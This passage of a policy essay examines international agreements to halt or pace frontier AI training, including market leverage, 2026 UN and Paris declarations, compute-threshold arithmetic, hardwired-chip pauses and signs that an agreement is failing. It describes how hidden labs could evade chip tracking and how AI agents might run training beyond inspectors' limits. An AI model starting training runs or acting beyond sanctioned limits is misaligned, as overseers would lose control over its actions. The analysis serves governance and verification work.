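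Many countries lack the people to use even that help. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, cites a count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and only six in low-income countries, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Shared safety institutes could train such teams and test models in local conditions. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that Singapore's institute already helps develop tests and common practices. A government with its own experts could check American or Chinese reports itself, and would have better reasons to support limits when the evidence justified them.

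### Markets and sanctions

Middle powers can also pressure the companies that build frontier models. In *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argue that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union should combine their markets and admit only AI companies that test their models before release and let independent auditors check them. The head of the Future of Life Institute would likewise exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

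Countries have more influence over a company when they act together, because the company compares the sales it would lose with the cost of obeying. Suppose a company has annual sales of $50 billion and the tests, including delays, would cost it $3 billion a year. A country that accounts for 2% of its sales can threaten it with a loss of only $1 billion, so the company would do better to leave that market. A group of countries that accounts for 20% can threaten it with a loss of $10 billion.

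The main limitation of using market access as leverage is that a company can train a model and use it for its own research without selling it. The danger from recursive self-improvement can therefore arise long before there is a product to restrict. Governments could require audits of training and internal use as a condition of selling anything at all, but a company that thought it was close to superintelligence might give up European sales for a year instead.

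Washington might also retaliate. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. European governments would have to weigh safer AI against losing the chips and models their economies use.

The harshest pressure would fall on states that refused to accept any limits. Scher and colleagues mention economic sanctions and visa bans, and propose ending sales of chips and chipmaking inputs to such states. Under this ban, a state with only 5,000 H100-equivalents would need about eight years for the training run in the breakout example. But if better methods cut the required compute by two-thirds each year, it could wait two years and then finish the run in less than 11 months. In that case, a chip ban without limits on research would gain about three years. Sanctions might persuade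 the government to join in that time, particularly if joining would still give it access to approved AI.

### What diplomats achieved in 2026

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments discuss policy. Neither body can set limits on AI or inspect data centres. In June 2026 the panel warned that AI "could cause catastrophic harm" and was outpacing governments' ability to adapt, according to UN India's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026). The first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, included 111 countries that had never taken part in international discussions of AI, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*.

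On 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, 22 of them published a joint statement initiated by Finland and Norway. They asked companies for mandatory tests and independent evaluation, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*). They also wanted UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. By late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed.

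The leaders asked governments only to explore an international AI agency, although this is often described as a call for one. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they did not specify the thresholds or create a mandatory testing system. The first signatories included the Netherlands, Germany, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, all of which matter to the supply or use of chips. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories at the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

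The next day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council on 23 September that governments cannot govern technology they do not understand. He wanted the UN to help countries share good practices and build their own expertise (The Business Times, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

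China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported stronger regulation, emergency mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Amodei asked the council for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards and better verification, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The weapons agreement might be the easiest of these to negotiate, since nearly every state has already renounced biological weapons.

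Two more declarations followed in November:

| Declaration | Support | Main aims | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland and Norway's call, 21 September | 32 states and the European Commission | Testing, incident reports, and exploring an international institution | Thresholds, money and a deadline |
| Paris Call, 9 November | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders | Common tests, public results, early warnings and ways to shut models down | A timetable and penalties |
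| Bridgetown call, 23 November | The UN and Barbados, as hosts | Talks on a global framework for managing AI risks | Funding, and any sign of American or Chinese commitment |

The Paris Call stands out because companies signed it alongside governments. Altman, Amodei and the US Treasury secretary were among those present (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad*, 2026). Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers, and the signatories agreed to collect non-sensitive test results in a public database. But the French announcement included neither a timetable nor sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Macron later argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles to gain market access (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). If the European Union adopted this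 idea, it would give the call some force.

In Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The deadline would be late 2027. He wants countries to coordinate their testing, standards and transparency rules while keeping compatible national systems. Gill says the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. It could help governments recognise a dangerous model but would not oblige anyone to stop training one. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take up the work.

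The next large meeting on AI is the Geneva summit in June 2027. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to arrive with a common safety agenda and clear red lines for frontier development. Britain also plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, and the G20 may be more useful because the United States and China are both members. At either meeting, middle powers could agree, without American approval, on tests that companies must pass to sell in their markets.

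### Rules that others make

At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said small states often have no say in rules that affect them. She agreed that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wants her government to buy only AI that it can shut off, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. An agreement between Washington and Beijing on how fast to train models would not give her either the compensation or the ability to shut AI off.

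Many governments also fear that limits would let the United States and China keep most of the chips and the strongest models, while others could not legally catch up. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives this fear some basis, because its five nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament but have not disarmed. India rejected the treaty as discriminatory and tested its own bomb in 1974.

A halt on frontier training would be fairer in one respect, because it would also bind the two leading countries. Pacing would be harder to defend to other countries, since American and Chinese companies would still advance while others might have to accept inspections without ever reaching the frontier.

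Even a fair limit could hurt countries that have benefited least from AI so far. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit that the technology needed to spread faster in poorer countries. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN panel, said models perform worse, and may be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. But governments could usually fix this without a frontier training run. The compute for training is roughly

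FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 70 billion weights on ten billion more tokens takes about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is below the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring would begin under MIRI's proposed agreement, if the agreement counted only the additional training. For many African languages, ten billion tokens is more text than anyone has collected, so the countries where they are spoken need data and money more urgently than permission to train. Guterres hopes to raise an initial $3 billion for a fund to help such countries, but the Barbados declaration names no donors.

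Governments would still object to having no vote. The ozone fund offers a possible compromise. Its committee has equal numbers of members from richer and poorer countries, and a decision needs a majority of each group. Negotiators could use that arrangement for decisions about money, access to models and complaints about inspectors, while a small council kept the power to tighten training limits quickly. Poorer countries would then have real influence over what they received in return for complying, but not over the limits themselves.

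### Building a third frontier

Some middle powers would rather build frontier AI than depend on anyone else's promises. Abecassis and colleagues call these countries "bridge powers". They argue that countries will become dependent on American or Chinese systems if they adopt them, and will fall behind economically and militarily if they don't. They propose a partnership in which members pool money, chips, researchers and data to develop models together, citing CERN and Airbus as precedents.

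The group compares this with three alternatives. A country that buys access to closed models gets good AI cheaply, but the supplier can cut it off. Open-weight models reduce this dependence, but they are less capable than the best models, and governments may stop companies from releasing stronger ones. National champions (companies that a single country supports) are expensive and duplicate one another's work.

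The partnership would be expensive. The group projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion, though it admits these figures are unreliable. The European Union alone has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, so a single frontier cluster looks affordable. Keeping up with American companies every year would be much harder, since they expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

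Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic about recruiting researchers, because 87 of the 100 most-cited people in machine learning come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who left those countries long ago for well-paid jobs in California, and many may not want to return. The partnership would also need advanced chips, mostly from American companies, so the US government could slow it by blocking their sale.

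The plan has mixed effects on the prospects of an agreement. Members would have something to bargain with, and they might be less afraid of accepting limits if their access to advanced AI were secure. But a third frontier developer would make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two teams to three raises the average risk of disaster from 67% to 75% when enmity is at its maximum and all teams know one another's capability. The partnership intends to develop AI responsibly, but it would face the same pressure to cut corners if it fell behind.

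What the members did with their models would also affect whether other states joined. At the General Assembly in September, Macron proposed that countries pool money and computing power to develop a frontier open-source model, according to 정's *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (2026). This would protect the model's users from being cut off by a foreign government, but it would also give every holdout a frontier model to build on. Abecassis and colleagues leave the choice to the founding members and assume for illustration that the members would license their models instead.

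Middle powers could make their partnership conflict less with an international agreement by promising in its founding treaty to stop frontier training once the United States and China accepted verified limits. They could start with data centres, shared testing and research on reliable AI, which would remain useful under almost any limits. But the promise would have little influence on the United States or China until the partnership was close enough to the frontier for them to want it to stop.

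## Revising the limits and ending the agreement

A training limit gets weaker every year even if everyone obeys it, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If methods improve by a factor of r each year, the time until a run at the legal limit is as good as a larger run would be today is

years = ln(larger run / legal limit) / ln r

MIRI's limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, and the run in the breakout example takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times as much. The table shows how long the limit would hold at three rates of improvement, and how much an agreement would have to slow research to make it hold longer. With a 50% slowdown, a year's progress takes two years.

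| Yearly improvement | Time until a 10²⁴ run matches today's 5 × 10²⁶ run | Slowdown needed for 10 years | Slowdown needed for 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 years | 43% | 81% |
| 6-fold | 3.5 years | 65% | 88% |
| 16-fold | 2.2 years | 78% | 93% |

Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024). Ho's team compared more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval was five to 14 months, or roughly 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year, so a sixfold rate is slightly above the fast end. A sixteenfold rate is a guess at what better AI assistants might achieve. If assistants doubled the historical speed of research, the threefold rate would become ninefold, and at two and a half times the speed it would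 become about sixteenfold.

Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at once. Another invention like that could make the limit much weaker with little warning.

Ho's team measured only how well models predict text, and developers have since found other ways to improve them. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that lawmakers were relying on the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to step-by-step reasoning. A limit on training compute does not count the compute that models use for this reasoning.

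MIRI's list of approved methods would stop legal developers from using most new methods in runs above 10²² FLOP. The weakening of the limits therefore matters most for hidden projects, which would ignore the list. These projects could also start from existing models. As of mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. MIRI's draft would allow no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on such models, but that limit would weaken in the same way.

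### How much a research ban could help

Nobody knows whether a ban could slow research by even 43%, but several effects would help. Researchers could not test their ideas in large training runs, and methods that work on small models sometimes fail at that scale. They would publish less, and many would change fields. Developers who are behind would also have no leader to learn from. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the American companies so closely.

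The main reason for doubt is that AI assistants can run a great many small experiments. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors limit how long agents may work on their own, monitor how much compute companies use to run models internally, and forbid agents from starting training runs. Those rules could work at known companies but not in a hidden laboratory.

Secrecy also does not stop other people from having the same idea. British intelligence had secretly worked out public-key cryptography, which protects most internet traffic, by 1973, and American academics reinvented it in 1976. A ban might well halve the speed of research for a few years, but slowing it by 81% for three decades would be extremely hard.

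### Keeping the limits up to date

Governments could lower the training limit as methods improve. If methods improve threefold each year, the limit would have to fall to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year and would reach 10²² FLOP after a little over four years. By then, the agreement would prohibit every run that it originally allowed with approval.

The limit of 16 chips would also have to fall until it covered home computers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that tracking chips does not fundamentally stop working at any particular cluster size, although violators could more easily get enough chips for a smaller cluster outside the agreement, for example by diverting them during transport. But this argument applies to new chips from a few factories, and millions of people already own gaming computers.

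Governments would also have to agree on each reduction. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could immediately change the training limits, the chip limit or the boundaries of banned research if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it. The council could also amend the main text by consensus. Other members could only recommend amendments, though they would attend a review conference every three years.

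A conference every three years is far too slow for updating a training limit, since methods would improve 27-fold between meetings if they improved threefold a year, and 216-fold if they improved sixfold. Conferences can also fail to reach agreement, as when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without a final document. Conferences are better suited to handling complaints about fairness. To update the limits, the technical body could test models that developers had legally trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and see how capable they were. It would also have to check whether new ways of prompting made old models more capable.

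The 30-day power is fast enough, but the veto makes it unreliable. If the two countries disagree, the old limit returns and keeps getting weaker. Negotiators could reverse this default by writing a schedule into the treaty that lowers the limit by two thirds every year unless both countries agree to stop it. A deadlock would then make the agreement stricter. If research turned out to be slow, the schedule would outlaw some harmless work, but the council could correct that later, whereas it could not undo the training of a dangerous model.

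When members of the ozone treaty cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most of the richer countries and most of the poorer ones can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The new limits bind every member six months after notification, without another round of ratification. An AI agreement could copy this procedure if national laws referred to the current limit instead of a fixed number. Otherwise, companies could ignore each change until their own legislature acted.

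Governments could also reduce the number of chips that can train models. MIRI's council could cap yearly production, so companies could replace old chips but not stockpile new ones. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that governments could halt production in the worst case, because there are so few factories and suppliers.

But if methods improved threefold each year, the world would have to retire two thirds of its training-capable chips every year to cancel out the gains. If it started with 45 million H100-equivalents, about 185,000 would remain after five years and about 760 after ten. Retiring chips could therefore offset better methods for several years, but hardly for decades.

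### Whether a hardwired pause could last ten years

The hardwired pause would replace training-capable chips with ones that can only run approved models. Its proposers think it could last a decade or more. Three of them estimate in Mint that a violator would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to get significantly beyond OpenAI's Astra. One of them, the statistician William Fithian, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that training Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips.

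If efficiency improves threefold a year, a violator could repeat a run that takes 100,000 chips today with about 11,000 after two years, 1,200 after four, fewer than 140 after six and two after ten. If inspectors could reliably find any group of 1,000 chips, the pause would hold for a little over four years against a project of Astra's size, and about two years longer against one that needed ten times as much compute. For the pause to last ten years against a project of Astra's size, it would have to keep the yearly improvement below 1.6-fold, a slowdown of 58%.

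The pause would itself slow research somewhat. Approved models might suggest new training methods, but researchers would have few chips to test them on outside the scientific preserves. Training-capable chips would also become old and scarce. Even so, inspectors who overlooked one chip in 10,000 would miss about 4,500 out of 45 million.

Fithian and his co-author Wesley Holliday assume that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other is pausing too. They acknowledge that the verification tools still need work. Ten years is a reasonable hope if the agreement also restricts research and accounts for nearly all the old chips. If research continues at its historical speed, four to six years is more realistic.

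### Deciding when to lift a halt

MIRI's draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once

- alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems,
- there is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work,
- strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous models, and
- a globally monitored project is ready to develop AI cautiously.

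World leaders could add conditions about unemployment, the concentration of power and international stability. The draft does not appoint anyone to judge whether the world has met these conditions. Since the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place indefinitely. A country that benefited from the halt could always argue that the scientific consensus was too weak, while AI companies would be tempted to claim too early that the conditions had been met.

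One solution would be to divide the decision between scientists and governments. A panel of scientists with no financial interest in AI companies could report on whether alignment methods work and publish any dissenting opinions. Governments could then decide whether their societies were ready. The safety thresholds in Alaga and Schuett's scheme may be practical after a single failed test, but nobody yet knows how to write such a threshold for superintelligence.

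Another problem is that, during a halt, the scientists could build a track record only on relatively weak models. Success on those models would be encouraging but could not prove that the same methods would work on superintelligence. If governments demanded proof, they might never lift the halt.

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that moratoriums on technologies have tended either to end quickly or to turn into indefinite bans, and that an indefinite pause on AI would probably do more harm than good. Its examples of short moratoriums include the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 US moratorium on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Scientists ended the first within about a year, after drawing up safety guidelines. The US government ended the second in 2017, when it introduced a system for reviewing such experiments. An AI halt would likewise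 be easier to end if somebody had already written the rules that would replace it.

A fixed first term would force governments to reconsider the agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty initially ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. But an AI agreement with a known end date would give every developer a date to start racing again. Negotiators could avoid this by requiring a vote on that date and keeping the limits in force until members agreed on what came next.

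### Lifting the limits in stages

The AI Futures Project proposes a stopgap pause, after which companies could advance further if they presented a strong safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough. The same approach could end a longer halt. If governments tripled the training limit every six months, it would rise from 10²⁴ FLOP to more than 5 × 10²⁶ in three years. At each stage, researchers would predict how the new models would behave and then test them. If the predictions were wrong, governments could postpone the next increase.

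The stages should probably get longer as models improve. *AI breakout time* points out that AI assistance makes the last steps towards a dangerous capability the quickest, so each increase would leave other countries less time to stop a violator.

Governments should also relax the limits on compute and methods separately. If methods had improved 30-fold since the halt began and governments allowed all the improvements at once, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be equivalent to a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old methods. That would exceed three of the planned increases combined, even though the official compute limit had not changed.

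### The overhang objection

Opponents of a pause fear that chips and ideas would accumulate during it and cause a sudden jump in capability when it ended. They call this an overhang. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in frontier training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. If a five-year halt stopped large training runs but nothing else, developers might be able to use about 1,000 times as much compute when it ended, with methods 243 times as efficient. Together, these gains would increase effective compute roughly 250,000-fold. Without the halt, developers would have made the same gains over five years and could have learned from the models in between.

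The size of the jump depends on what else the halt restricts. If the agreement halved the speed of research and let factories make chips only to replace old ones, the jump after the same five years would be about 16-fold. The objection is therefore strong against a halt that limits only training, and is one of the better arguments for MIRI's unpopular limits on research and chip production. Companies would also have less reason to buy chips if they could not train new models, but many would still want ordinary chips for inference and could use those for training later.

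Hardwired chips would largely avoid this problem, because there would be no large stock of training-capable chips when the pause ended. Factories would first have to switch back to making them, which inspectors could see.

Lifting the limits in stages would spread out any remaining jump in capabilities, but only if governments were still in control when the halt ended. If the agreement collapsed, developers could immediately use all the accumulated chips and ideas, and each would fear that its rivals had already started. The overhang is therefore most dangerous when an agreement fails unexpectedly, so governments have a strong reason to watch for early signs of collapse.

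### Signs that an agreement is failing

One sign is growth in hidden computing capacity, which inspectors could underestimate if they only counted missing chips. Suppose 10,000 chips are missing when the agreement begins, and that number stays the same. At the threefold annual rate, after two years those chips could do the work that would have taken 90,000 at the start. *The Closing Window* (2026) also warns that better algorithms and training across many sites are more dangerous when hardware is untracked. Inspectors should therefore multiply their estimate of missing chips by the improvement in methods, and report whether the result is rising.

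Missed inspections and late reports are easy to notice. MIRI's draft agreement would require governments to update their chip registers every 90 days and announce chip transfers 14 days in advance, so a late report would show up quickly. A single delay may mean little, but a long interruption can come before a country suspends an agreement. Inspections under the New START nuclear treaty stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia refused to let them resume in August 2022, and it suspended the treaty six months later. An AI agreement should set a date by which inspectors must return after any interruption.

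Exemptions can weaken an agreement without anyone breaking it. The technical body in MIRI's proposed agreement could allow runs above the normal limit for self-driving cars, medicine or safety tests. Each exemption might be sensible, so the total compute they cover is more informative than the reasons for any one of them. Under the ozone treaty, American exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide shrank from about 9,500 tonnes in 2005 to under 300 in 2016. If AI exemptions grew every year instead, the official limit would restrict developers less and less.

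A withdrawal notice is the clearest sign that a country plans to leave an agreement, and usually one of the last. The United States announced that it intended to leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ten months before it did, but gave formal notice only six months before. MIRI's draft requires longer notice, but Scher and colleagues worry that if one country leaves, others might follow. Governments should ask questions well before a member gives notice, for instance when it starts stockpiling chips or moves experienced AI researchers into military facilities.

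Some losses are also much harder to reverse than others. *The Closing Window* rates the growing influence of AI companies as reversible, a loss of the ability to track new chips as difficult to reverse, and the release of autonomous models or a shift to new ways of developing AI as almost impossible to reverse. A leaked training method that needs only a few chips should therefore prompt an emergency meeting within days, while there is time to wait for an explanation if a chip register is late.

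If the agreement keeps getting weaker, leaders may have to choose between the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence and the risk of abandoning the limits and building it themselves. They could reduce that danger by agreeing in advance to a fallback: raising the limits together in small steps while keeping the inspectors in place. This would give up the halt, but it would be safer than an open race, and much easier to negotiate before any of them had accused another of cheating.
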